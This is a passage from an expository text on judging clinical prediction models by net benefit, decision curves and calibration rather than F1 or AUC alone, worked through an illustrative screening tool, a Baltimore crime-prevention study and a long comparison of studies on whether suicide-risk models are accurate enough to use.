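The threshold depends on the treatment as well as on the consequences of false alarms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is one percentage point, which matches the risk of the side effect. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

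A stricter cut-off can produce a net benefit from a tool that seems worthless. Halving *e* to 0.15 lowers *b* to $2,000 and, as shown earlier, eliminates the net benefit of flagging 600 people. Flagging only the top 200 would still give a net benefit of 70 × $2,000 − 130 × $500 = $75,000. A disappointing treatment effect is therefore a reason to try a stricter cut-off before giving up on the tool.

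Doctors who can't put *b* and *c* in dollars can often say how many people they would test to find one case. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) imagine a urologist working out a range for prostate biopsies this way. Her limit of ten biopsies per aggressive cancer gives the 10% threshold used earlier. She thinks nobody whose risk is below 5% should have a biopsy, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. She also can't imagine many patients refusing one if their risk is above 20%. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a wider range, 5% to 40%, for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model.

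Van Calster and colleagues object to the common practice of choosing the cut-off that maximises a statistic such as the Youden index, which is recall plus specificity minus one. The Youden index is highest when the cut-off is a risk equal to the base rate. For the illustrative tool, that cut-off would be 2%, whatever a false alarm costs. The tool would then flag everyone in the 1,200 and many more people whose flags lose money.

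### Why F1 picks the wrong cut-off

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and can also be written as

F1 = 2 × true positives / (people flagged + real cases)

It is highest for the illustrative tool when only 200 people are flagged, so an analyst who relied on it would forgo $75,000.

Flagging another group of people raises F1 only if the share of real cases in that group is more than half the current F1. At 200 flags, F1 is 0.35, so the share in the next group would need to be above 17.5%. Among the next 400 people it is 12.5%, so flagging them would make money but lower F1.

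This implicit threshold does not depend on *b* or *c*, and it rises as the model improves. With an F1 of 0.80, a model could not flag anyone with a risk below 40%, even if a false alarm cost no more than a text message.

Some analysts use F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight. The three illustrative cut-offs have F2 scores of 0.35, 0.43 and 0.38, so the best cut-off scores highest, but only by luck. If *e* fell to 0.15, the best of the three would be 200 flags, but 600 would still have the highest F2.

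Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria, and F1 was the only one that failed both. The first is that a measure should be "proper", meaning that no model has a better expected score than one that gives the correct probabilities. The second is that it should either measure only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of errors. F1 ignores true negatives, so it mixes statistical performance with a judgement about what matters that nobody has made for the decision in question.

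### Reading a decision curve

The developers of a model rarely know *b* and *c* for every hospital that might use it. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a method that needs only the data on which the model is tested. It calculates net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, and readers can look up their own. With *N* people and a threshold probability of *t*,

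net benefit = true positives / *N* − (false positives / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The last fraction is the odds at the threshold, which equal *c* / *b*. For the illustrative tool, the odds are 0.1 and the formula gives the same 0.0072 true positives per person as before, worth $360,000 across the 10,000 people.

The threshold in this formula determines both whom the tool flags and how much weight a false alarm gets. Suppose the three illustrative cut-offs are scores of 20%, 9.1% and 3%. The table gives net benefit in true positives per 10,000 people.

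| Threshold probability (illustrative) | People flagged by the tool | Using the tool | Flagging everyone | Flagging no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,200 | 118 | −103 | 0 |
| 9.1% | 600 | 72 | −780 | 0 |
| 20% | 200 | 38 | −2,250 | 0 |

A decision curve plots the last three columns as lines, with the threshold on the horizontal axis. The strategy with the highest line at a given threshold is the best one for anyone with that threshold. Flagging no one always scores zero. The line for flagging everyone crosses zero where the threshold equals the base rate, 2% in this example, and then falls quickly.

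Each point on the curve assumes a different cost for a false alarm, so the higher value at a cut-off of 3% (118, against 72 at 9.1%) doesn't make 3% the better choice. The 118 applies only if a false alarm costs about 3% as much as a detection is worth. For a hospital where it costs 10% as much, the 1,200 flags at the 3% cut-off are worth 150 − 105 = 45, or $225,000.

The best strategy can change with the threshold, as it does for the prostate marker in Vickers and colleagues' 2016 paper. At a threshold of 10%, using the marker is slightly worse than biopsying everyone. Above about 11% it is better, and at 20% it is ahead by the equivalent of 3.25 cancers per 100 men. Vickers and colleagues also plotted a hypothetical statistical model that was better than both strategies at every threshold from 5% to 20%, so urologists would not need to agree on a threshold before using it.

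The method can also include the burden of the test itself. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the doctor would do 30 MRI scans, the burden is 1/30, or 3.3 true positives per 100 people. If the prostate marker had needed a scan, this burden would have cancelled its whole advantage at the 20% threshold.

Published curves can be read the same way. The model in *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* predicts an inflammatory reaction after aneurysm repair. At a threshold of 20%, its net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients. Treating everyone had a net benefit of −4.0, which implies that about 17% of the patients had the reaction. A perfect model would therefore have had a net benefit of 17, and this one achieved about 40% of that. In a later group of patients, its net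 benefit was slightly lower, at 5.9 per 100.

A high net benefit can be mostly due to the base rate. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX scored 0.44, far higher than 0.067, but giving every woman advanced surgery would have scored 0.43. The difference is about 1.4 true positives per 100 women. A false positive counts for a ninth of a true positive at this threshold, so the difference is equivalent to 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women with no extra missed cancers. Vickers and colleagues' 2019 guide recommends this second form when the usual practice is to treat everyone.

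Some well-known models do not pass the test. The 2016 paper describes a British study of models that predict heart disease, in which the Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cut-off. QRISK, a model built on British data, did better.

### Calibration

The threshold probability works as a cut-off only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 10% of people with a score of 10% are real cases. If every score from the illustrative tool were half the true risk, a cut-off of 9.1% would flag only people whose true risk was at least 18%. The hospital would then flag few people beyond the top 200 and miss most of the $75,000 that flagging the next 400 could bring.

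The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the most widely reported measure of medical models, cannot detect this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a random case a higher score than a random non-case. The 2019 guide points out that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and decline a biopsy.

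Flores and colleagues reproduced a simulation in which several versions of a model had the same AUC, 0.75, and differed only in calibration. At a threshold of 10%, the well-calibrated version had a net benefit of 0.12, and one that severely underestimated risk had 0.04. Treating everyone had a net benefit of 0.11, so it would have been better for patients than using the version that underestimated risk.

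Real models have milder versions of the same fault. The ADNEX data contained 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues found that, if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery, a cut-off score of 6% led to the least total harm, although the threshold probability for that ratio is 10%. A hospital can correct for this by lowering the cut-off or by recalibrating, which means fitting a simple formula that converts each score into a more accurate probability. Recalibrating is more useful if doctors also see the scores, or if different patients have different thresholds.

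Recalibrating ADNEX raised its recall and lowered its precision and specificity. Accuracy and F1 got noticeably worse, even though the probabilities were closer to the truth. Because these measures are not proper, a developer trying to improve them might have left the model uncorrected.

A model that predicts the correct total number of cases can still overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones. With a single cut-off, these errors affect decisions only when they put people on the wrong side of it, so the part of the calibration plot around the threshold deserves the most attention. At a threshold of 9.1%, for example, estimating a true risk of 60% as 40% does no harm because both values are above the cut-off.

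*Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts* (Millard and Flach, 2025) suggests adding a line to the decision curve that shows the net benefit the model would have with the best possible cut-off at each threshold. The gap between this line and the model's curve is the net benefit that recalibration alone could add. If the gap is small and the net benefit is poor, the model needs better predictors.

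### The Baltimore boys

Salkever and colleagues chose a cut-off for their crime-prevention programme by trying different ones on the data for the 542 boys mentioned earlier, who started first grade in eastern Baltimore in the mid-1980s. A regression model estimated each boy's risk of going to prison by age 26 from his family background and from ratings by his first-grade teacher and classmates. As before, the cost was $4,355 per boy and the benefit was $20,000 per future prisoner.

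| Cut-off | Boys enrolled | Later in prison | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 542 | 90 | −$560,410 |
| 0.25 | 145 | 55 | $468,525 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | −$4,355 |

The paper reports the net benefits, which imply the numbers of boys at the two higher cut-offs. At a cut-off of 0.7, the programme would have enrolled one boy, who never went to prison.

At a cut-off of 0.25, 38% of the enrolled boys later went to prison. So did 35 (8.8%) of the 397 boys below the cut-off, and enrolling all 397 would have lost just over $1 million. On these figures, even a programme that had the money to help every boy would have done better to leave most of them out.

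The threshold probability is 21.8%, the same as the break-even precision calculated earlier. The best cut-off in the data was slightly higher, but net benefit barely changed between 24% and 28%. The best cut-offs for two other versions of the model were 22% and 26%. With only 90 future prisoners, a few boys can move the best cut-off by several percentage points, so these results are consistent with the theoretical threshold.

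Salkever and colleagues used the same boys to fit the model, choose the cut-off and calculate the net benefit, so their estimate of $468,525 is probably too optimistic. They recommend repeating the whole procedure on random resamples of the data to see how much the results vary. Calculating the cut-off from the costs instead would remove one source of optimism, if the scores are calibrated.

A simpler model in the same paper illustrates the role of the threshold. It sorted the boys into three groups based on how often classmates said each boy started fights and how his teacher rated his progress. In these groups, 8.4%, 17.6% and 31.0% later went to prison. Only the last group was above the 21.8% threshold, and enrolling only that group gave the highest net benefit, $216,595. Collecting better information about the boys raised net benefit much more than refining the formula did. The fuller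 model's net benefit was more than twice as high, and changing the form of its equation altered that figure by only about 3%.

### When there are only so many places

Many organisations cannot follow up everyone above the threshold. They can rank people by risk and follow up the top *k*, where *k* is the number of places. If the illustrative clinic has room for 200 people, its net benefit is $285,000.

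Extra places for the next 400 people would be worth an average of $187.50 each. The first are worth more, because they go to people with a risk of almost 20%, for whom a flag is worth nearly $600. The value falls to zero at a risk of 9.1%. A nurse who could see all 400 would therefore be worth hiring for up to $75,000 beyond the follow-up costs already included in *b* and *c*. A clinic with room for 1,200 people should leave half the places empty or use them for something else.

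Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use the term "realized net benefit" for the net benefit a model can achieve with the resources available. In their example, a model recommends patients for intensive care but only three beds are free, so correctly flagging a fourth patient brings no benefit. They then consider a softer limit, where the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive does more harm.

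A softer limit like this creates two thresholds. Suppose the illustrative clinic can see 200 people in normal hours and any number in overtime, at an extra $300 each. In overtime, *b* is $4,700 and *c* is $800, so the threshold rises to $800 / $5,500, or 14.5%. The clinic should use overtime for people above that risk, while those between 9.1% and 14.5% should wait for a place in normal hours.

With a fixed number of places, precision among the top *k* is a good way to compare models because, as Flores and colleagues prove, it ranks them in the same order as net benefit. If every model flags exactly *k* people, each extra true positive replaces a false positive, so the models differ only in how many true positives they find. A second illustrative tool that found 80 cases in its top 200 instead of 70 would be worth 10 × $5,500 = $55,000 more.

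Comparing models by precision among the top *k* is valid only if they were tested on the same people, and everyone in the top *k* should be above the threshold probability. The comparison also shows only which model is best, and even that model may have a negative net benefit. If a clinic insisted on filling 1,200 places, precision among the top 1,200 would rank the tools correctly but would not show that filling those places was a mistake.

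Calibration has no effect on this ranking, but the clinic still needs it to judge whether the last people on the list are worth seeing. When capacity fixes the number of flags, a model that ranks patients better reaches more cases. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models for preventing hospital readmissions that led staff to see roughly the same number of patients. The one with the higher AUC, 0.85 compared with 0.73, correctly predicted many more readmissions and saved significantly more money.

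*Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (2026) reports figures for different capacities, based on 617,841 discharges from Mayo Clinic hospitals. The last two columns below come from subtracting each group from the next larger one and use the study's assumption that follow-up prevents 20% of readmissions.

| Patients followed up | Precision, all of them | Precision, patients added | Follow-ups per readmission averted, patients added |
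|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 7 |
| Top 10% | 57.2% | 40.1% | 12 |
| Top 20% | 43.1% | 29.0% | 17 |

A hospital willing to make up to 15 follow-ups per readmission averted should stop somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20% of patients, because patients in that range need an average of 17. The study reports an average of 11.6 for the top 20% as a whole, which would wrongly suggest following up all of them.

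The study also predicted readmissions for separate periods after discharge. In the first week, precision was 58.3% for the top 5% of patients and 36.4% for the top 10%, which means it was only 14.5% among the patients added by expanding from 5% to 10%. In the second week, precision for the top 5% was 16.0%. If a contact costs the same and works equally well in either week, extra places are therefore worth about the same in both. Comparing 36.4% with 16.0% would wrongly favour expanding the first-week service, because the 36.4% includes the top 5% of patients, whom that service already covers.

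Patients leave hospital on different days, so staff can't rank a whole month's discharges before calling the first patient. They can use as a cut-off the score that would have produced the right number of flags in past months, but some weeks will have too many flags and others too few. This unevenness loses part of the net benefit calculated for a perfect ranking.

### Which measure to use

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that studies of medical models always report the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of scores for cases and non-cases. The AUC and the calibration plot help developers improve a model, and net benefit shows whether using it would lead to better decisions. They advise against 15 of the 32 measures they examined, including accuracy and F1.

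Van Calster and colleagues also argue that how rare a condition is and how serious the errors are must be kept separate, and that the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every cut-off, measures neither clearly. Some researchers prefer this area to the AUC, which they consider misleading when cases are rare. The dispute matters little for choosing a cut-off, because both areas average over cut-offs that nobody would use.

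Flores and colleagues base their recommendations on whether the number of places is fixed and whether the threshold is known. For a fixed and known number of places, they accept precision among the top *k*. If the number of places varies, they recommend the AUC. If people can be flagged independently and the threshold is known, they recommend net benefit. They think decisions are most often independent with an uncertain threshold, and for these they recommend a version of the Brier score.

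The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. It equals the average loss from a model's decisions over all possible relative weights of false positives and false negatives. These include weights no doctor would accept, so the score can favour the less useful option. In a simulation that Flores and colleagues reproduced, a test with high recall had a Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.20 from assuming that nobody was ill. But at a threshold of 5%, the test had a net benefit of 0.17, while assuming that nobody was ill had none.

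They propose averaging only over thresholds that someone might reasonably hold. With a range of 5% to 20%, the test scored 0.12 and the assumption 0.35, which ranks them correctly. They also tried this on four models that predict breast cancer, for which experts recommend preventive treatment at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. One they had adjusted for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four, but its average loss within the recommended range was about 18% lower than the others'.

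This average is convenient for choosing one model for many users, but it can hide that one model is better at a 5% cut-off and another at 20%. A decision curve would show this difference.

Millard and Flach compare decision curves with Brier curves, which plot the loss at each threshold. The area under a Brier curve is the Brier score. At any single threshold, both curves rank the models the same way. But they scale improvements differently across thresholds, because net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1, while the Brier curve fixes the combined weight of a false positive and a false negative. In one example, model B beats model A by finding ten more cases per 100 people at a threshold of 10%, and by avoiding ten more false positives per 100 at a threshold of 90%. The Brier curve shows the same improvement at both thresholds, but the gain in net benefit is nine times as large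 at 90% as at 10%.

Millard and Flach consider this a reason to prefer Brier curves, which is reasonable for a model with a wide range of uses. But it makes little difference for most screening tools. Between thresholds of 5% and 20%, the same gap in Brier loss corresponds to gaps in net benefit that differ by less than a fifth. A hospital that knows its own *b* and *c* has one threshold and needs only the net benefit there, which converts easily into dollars.

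The choice between these two curves also matters less than the fact that researchers rarely publish either. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that decision curve analysis was still uncommon. In a large comparison that included it, machine learning had a modest advantage over the established risk score.

A more fundamental objection is that many decisions have more than two options. A doctor may offer advice at low risk, tablets at moderate risk and a specialist appointment at high risk. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such cases with a weighted area under a rescaled net benefit curve. The measure also applies to a single treatment if the best threshold varies between patients.

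When there are only a few options, calculating the net benefit of each one for the people who would get it is enough. Suppose the illustrative clinic could send a $10 letter that averts 2% of losses. The letter's *b* is $390 and its *c* is $10, so the threshold is 2.5%. Sending it to the 600 people ranked just below the main cut-off would gain 30 × $390 − 570 × $10 = $6,000, whereas giving them the full follow-up would lose $135,000. The continuous version is better suited to care that changes gradually with risk, such as how often patients have check-ups, but someone then has to decide how much weight to give each threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside decision curves, which show the result at each threshold separately.

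## Base rates, with suicide-risk prediction as the example

A tool that produces a net benefit in one population can produce a net loss in another where the condition is rarer, even if it separates cases from non-cases equally well. Suicide-risk models are a good example because suicide is rare even among patients whom doctors worry about. Researchers also disagree sharply about whether the models are accurate enough to use.

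### How precision depends on the base rate

Precision can be calculated from the base rate π, recall and specificity. A tool correctly flags π × recall of the population and wrongly flags (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) of it, so

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose the illustrative tool keeps its 60% recall and 4.9% false-positive rate but screens 10,000 people in places where the condition is less common.

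| Base rate (illustrative) | True positives | False positives | Precision | Net benefit | Recall needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 480 | 20% | $360,000 | 24% |
| 1% | 60 | 485 | 11% | $58,000 | 48% |
| 0.81% | 49 | 486 | 9.1% | $0 | 60% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 487 | 5.8% | −$94,000 | 97% |

When the base rate falls, true positives fall in proportion, but false positives hardly change because nearly everyone was already a non-case. Halving the base rate from 2% to 1% therefore removes $300,000 of benefit and leaves the cost of false alarms at about $240,000. The break-even precision stays at 9.1%, but the recall needed to reach it doubles each time the base rate halves.

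The positive likelihood ratio, recall divided by the false-positive rate, makes these calculations quicker. For the illustrative tool it is about 12. Multiplying the odds that a person is a case by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. At a base rate of 2%, the odds before the flag are 1 to 49 and the odds after it are 1 to 4, which is a precision of 20%. At 0.5%, the odds before the flag are 1 to 199, so the tool would need a ratio of about 20 to reach the break-even odds of 1 to 10.

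Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculate that raising a 1% risk to 10%, 25% or 50% requires likelihood ratios of 11, 33 and 99 respectively. They doubt that ratios this large are achievable in suicide prediction. Requiring 50% precision for an outcome this rare rules out every model in practice.

A stricter cut-off can sometimes compensate for a low base rate. The cut-off that flagged the top 200 people in the original illustrative population had a recall of 35% and a false-positive rate of 1.3%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 26. At a base rate of 0.5%, it would find 17.5 cases on average and raise 132 false alarms. The net benefit would be about $21,500, so the tool would still be useful, but for far fewer people.

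### Precision from case-control studies

Researchers who study rare outcomes often compare people who had the outcome with a sample of people who did not, sometimes using one control per case. This saves money, but it means the researchers choose the base rate in their sample. If they tested the illustrative tool on 200 cases and 200 controls, it would flag 120 cases and about 10 controls, for a precision of 92%. An analyst who applied that precision to 10,000 people with a base rate of 0.5% would expect two or three false alarms and a net benefit of about $149,000. The tool would actually raise 487 false alarms and lose $94,000.

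*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies, 17 of which had a case-control design. One Turkish study in the review compared patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Cases made up 45% of its 218 participants, and its model had a precision of 83.5%. The review's cohort studies, which followed whole groups of patients, had an average base rate for self-harm of 2.1% a year. At that base rate, the Turkish model would have a precision of about 12% with the same recall and specificity.

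Recalculating precision with the formula above corrects for the artificial base rate, and so does weighting the sample. Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, sampled veterans so that there were about 17 control hospitalisations for each hospitalisation followed by suicide. They then weighted each person by the inverse of their probability of being selected. Among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, the weighted precision over 12 months was 1.2%, while the unweighted figure would have been roughly 20%.

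A study that uses healthy volunteers as controls will overstate recall, specificity or both, because healthy volunteers are easier to tell apart from suicidal patients than other psychiatric patients are. For self-harm, Spittal and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.93 and recall of 82% in case-control studies, compared with 0.80 and 46% in cohort studies. Specificity was lower in the case-control studies (91% against 95%), so looser cut-offs explain some of the gap in recall, but they cannot explain the difference in AUC.

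### When recall and specificity change too

The illustrative table assumes that only the base rate changes. In practice, a population with a higher base rate usually has more of the risk factors the model uses, so non-cases also get higher scores.

REACH VET, a suicide-prevention programme for US veterans, uses a model each month to predict Veterans Health Administration patients' risk of suicide over the next 30 days, and follows up the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* gives an annual suicide rate of about 150 per 100,000 among veterans involved with the criminal justice system and about 40 per 100,000 among other patients. If the model had the same likelihood ratio in both groups, its precision would be nearly four times as high for the veterans involved with the justice system. But *Evaluating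 the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports a precision only twice as high for these veterans as for patients overall (0.10% compared with 0.05%).

The difference is due to recall, the share of suicides the model found, which was 17.6% among the veterans with legal involvement and 1.9% overall. These figures imply that the model flagged about 2% of these veterans, so a cut-off that was very strict for most patients was much looser for them.

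The base rate also depends on the length of follow-up. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* reports that precision among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk was 0.19% over seven days and 1.6% over 180 days. Recall was similar, at 41% and 45%, so nearly all of the increase in precision came from the larger number of suicides in the longer period. An analyst should choose the period over which they expect the intervention to work.

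A model sometimes ranks people less accurately in a new place. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested two published models on 16,835 adults. For suicide attempts within 90 days, one model had an AUC of 0.81 and the other had an AUC of 0.68, barely better than the 0.66 of an existing screening indicator. Nobody could have calculated these results from the base rate, so a health system needs to test the model on its own records.

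### How accurate a suicide-risk model has to be

*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) estimated how accurate a model must be for screening to be cost-effective. The study simulated US adults, average age 49, who had a primary-care doctor. Each year, 175 per 100,000 attempted suicide and 15 per 100,000 died by suicide. Everyone the model flagged had an extra appointment costing $76 and was then offered either follow-up phone calls or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment. The study assumed that the benefit lasted a year, and counted the programme as cost-effective if it cost the health-care sector no more than $150,000 per QALY.

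| | Follow-up calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk of an attempt | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Cost per patient treated | $96 | $1,088 |
| Share who accept | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| Recall required at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| Precision required, suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Precision required, suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

A relative risk of 0.83 means the calls reduce attempts by 17%. The required recall is uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 7% to 37% for the calls and 23% to 60% for CBT.

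CBT needs a more accurate model than calls do to be cost-effective, because it costs so much more. With a recall of 25%, offering CBT to flagged patients would prevent three times as many deaths as offering calls (1.56 per 100,000 people a year, compared with 0.52). But it would cost $221,000 per QALY, compared with $107,000 for calls.

The break-even calculation gives a required precision of 0.8% for the appointment and calls, or 124 false alarms for every correct flag. The appointment and calls together cost about $171 per flag. At that precision, averting one attempt takes about 750 flags and costs roughly $130,000. At the precision required for CBT, it takes about 127 flags at about $1,050 each, which also comes to roughly $130,000. Both requirements therefore imply that averting an attempt is worth about $130,000, which doesn't seem excessive given that one attempt in 11 is fatal in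 the simulation.

Ross and colleagues then varied their assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Recall required, calls | Precision required, calls | Recall required, CBT | Precision required, CBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 17% | 0.79% | 36% | 1.65% |
| Base rate halved | 34% | 0.77% | 72% | 1.60% |
| Treatment effect halved | 34% | 1.60% | 74% | 3.37% |
| Only 50% accept | 25% | 1.16% | 39% | 1.80% |
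| Intervention costs 50% more | 22% | 1.01% | 52% | 2.41% |

The required precision here is for predicting suicide attempts. Halving the base rate leaves it almost unchanged, because the cost of a flag and the value of a correct one stay the same. However, the required sensitivity doubles, because at 95% specificity the model still flags about 5% of patients and there are half as many attempts to find. Halving the treatment effect doubles both requirements, since each correct flag is then worth half as much. Lower uptake matters more for the calls than for CBT because patients who refuse still have the $76 appointment, which is a large part of the cost of the calls, the cheaper programme.

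A health system with a different base rate can therefore use this study's precision requirements but must recalculate the recall requirements. It should also consider that the simulation includes no effects of a false alarm other than the cost of follow-up, because Ross and colleagues found no primary care data on stigma or on side benefits such as relief from depression. If the average flagged patient lost 0.001 QALYs, or about nine hours of full health, from being told about a high suicide risk, each flag would cost $150 more at $150,000 per QALY. The precision required for the calls would then rise from 0.8% to about 1.5%.

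Ross and colleagues compared their requirements with three published models, which had recalls of 26%, 33% and 48% at 95% specificity. All three were accurate enough for the calls, and one was accurate enough for CBT. The researchers recommended pilot programmes but thought large-scale use would be premature, because most of the evidence on treatment came from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt.

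### The case against using the models

Spittal and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the models' accuracy is "too low to be useful" for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. In the cohort studies of suicide, pooled specificity was 95% but pooled recall was only 45%, so the models rated more than half of the people who later died by suicide as low-risk. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, so the true accuracy may well be worse.

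They also calculated how a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, close to the best of their pooled results, would perform in different populations. The last column below adds the risk among people the model does not flag, using the negative likelihood ratio of 0.6 from the cohort studies.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision | Risk if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
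| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 1.2% |
| Self-harm again after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% | 10% |

The 0.1% precision is low, but it is above the 0.07% that Ross and colleagues require for follow-up calls and below the 0.15% they require for CBT. The comparison is rough because the populations differ. Spittal and colleagues used a global suicide rate of about 10 per 100,000, while the rate in the American simulation was about 15. At that higher rate, a likelihood ratio of 10 would give a precision of 0.15%, the minimum for CBT. The ratio comes largely from studies of hospital and psychiatric patients and might differ in primary care.

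The two papers therefore disagree about how much accuracy is enough, and hardly at all about how accurate the models are. A recall of 45% at 95% specificity meets both recall requirements that Ross and colleagues set.

Spittal and colleagues say that precision would be high enough for clinical use only with a likelihood ratio of at least 50 and a base rate of at least 6.5%, or a likelihood ratio of at least 20 and a base rate of at least 16%. Either combination gives a precision of about 78%. Under the break-even formula, a 78% minimum makes sense if a false alarm does about 3.5 times as much harm as a correct flag does good. That could be true if a flag leads to involuntary psychiatric admission, but it seems unlikely if it leads to a phone call.

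They object to the simulation because a high cut-off gives the intervention to few people and misses most of those who will harm themselves. Both points are true, but neither is a reason to prefer having no model, since the missed patients would not have received the intervention without one either. The objections are good ones if the alternative is to help everyone.

For patients treated in hospital for self-harm, Spittal and colleagues recommend helping everyone, with an assessment of each patient's needs and effective aftercare. Net benefit supports this because even the patients the model doesn't flag have a 10% risk of harming themselves again within a year, not because precision is low. If the American thresholds of 0.8% and 1.7% are even roughly right for these patients, all of them are well above both, and a model has nobody to exclude. In primary care, where about 0.2% of patients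 attempt suicide each year, offering the calls to everyone would cost far too much, so there is a reason to use a model.

A low score can also do harm if it reassures staff, another concern in the review. In the illustrative example, suppose staff stop offering routine help to unflagged people, and this help would have averted 10% of losses among the 80 missed cases. The lost benefit would be 80 × $2,000 = $160,000, nearly half of the tool's net benefit, before counting any savings from not providing that help. The earlier rule that missed cases add no cost holds only if the tool leaves their care unchanged.

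Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) defend the models in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*. They argue that precision means little unless we know what happens after a patient is flagged, and that critics should look at calibration and net benefit instead. Fazel helped develop OxSATS, one of the tools they discuss, which estimates a patient's risk of suicide in the year after self-harm. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also cite an economic evaluation of a related tool, *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness*, which estimated a saving of about £300 per patient assessed and a gain of 0.01 QALYs a year.

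The OxMIS result depends on a different comparison from the one in primary care, because part of the gain came from sparing low-risk patients the harms of preventive treatment they would otherwise have received. A model can therefore be worth using because it flags fewer people than doctors do, even if most of its flags are false.

### Whether the interventions work

One can also run the simulation backwards to find how effective an intervention has to be at the accuracy that models already have. The required recall is roughly inversely proportional to the treatment effect. With a recall of 45% at 95% specificity, the calls would have to reduce attempts by about 6%, well below the assumed 17%. CBT would have to reduce them by about 42%, which is closer to the assumed 53%. Better prediction would therefore make a real difference for CBT. For the calls, the models are already more accurate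 than they need to be if the assumed effect is right, so the dispute is mainly about whether calling people works.

The largest relevant trial had discouraging results. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) randomised 18,882 outpatients in four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. One group continued with usual care, another was offered care management (regular outreach and help with follow-up appointments), and the third was offered online training in four dialectical behaviour therapy skills, such as mindfulness and paced breathing. Staff delivered both programmes mostly through online messages.

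The trial assigned patients before anyone contacted them, according to its protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*. The results therefore include people who never replied, whom a health system would also encounter if it acted on a list of flagged patients. Only 31% of those offered care management and 39% of those offered skills training participated actively.

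| Group | Self-harm within 18 months | Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 3.1% | 1 |
| Care management | 3.3% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 3.9% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

The percentages come from a summary by the Duke Clinical Research Institute. The paper's abstract gives 3.27% for usual care, the same as for care management, which fits the hazard ratio less well. A hazard ratio above 1 means self-harm was more frequent than under usual care, so offering the skills training appears to have done harm. In that case *e* was negative, and finding more real cases would have made the result worse.

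Poor accuracy cannot explain this failure, because a risk of 3.1% over 18 months is about 2% a year, which is above the precision that Ross and colleagues require for either intervention. Simon and colleagues say their results show that these low-intensity programmes had no benefit over usual care, and are not an argument against identifying people at risk (Psychiatric News, 2022). That seems fair, because online messages are a weaker treatment than the phone calls in the simulation, let alone a course of CBT. The trial also does not rule out a small benefit from care management, since its confidence interval just excludes a 17% reduction but includes the 6% that would be enough.

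But low uptake raises that minimum. If only 31% of flagged patients accepted the calls, the calls would have to reduce attempts by about 13% among those who accepted, because everyone flagged would still have the $76 appointment. The simulation's 99.4% uptake came from a trial among military personnel who had already had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt.

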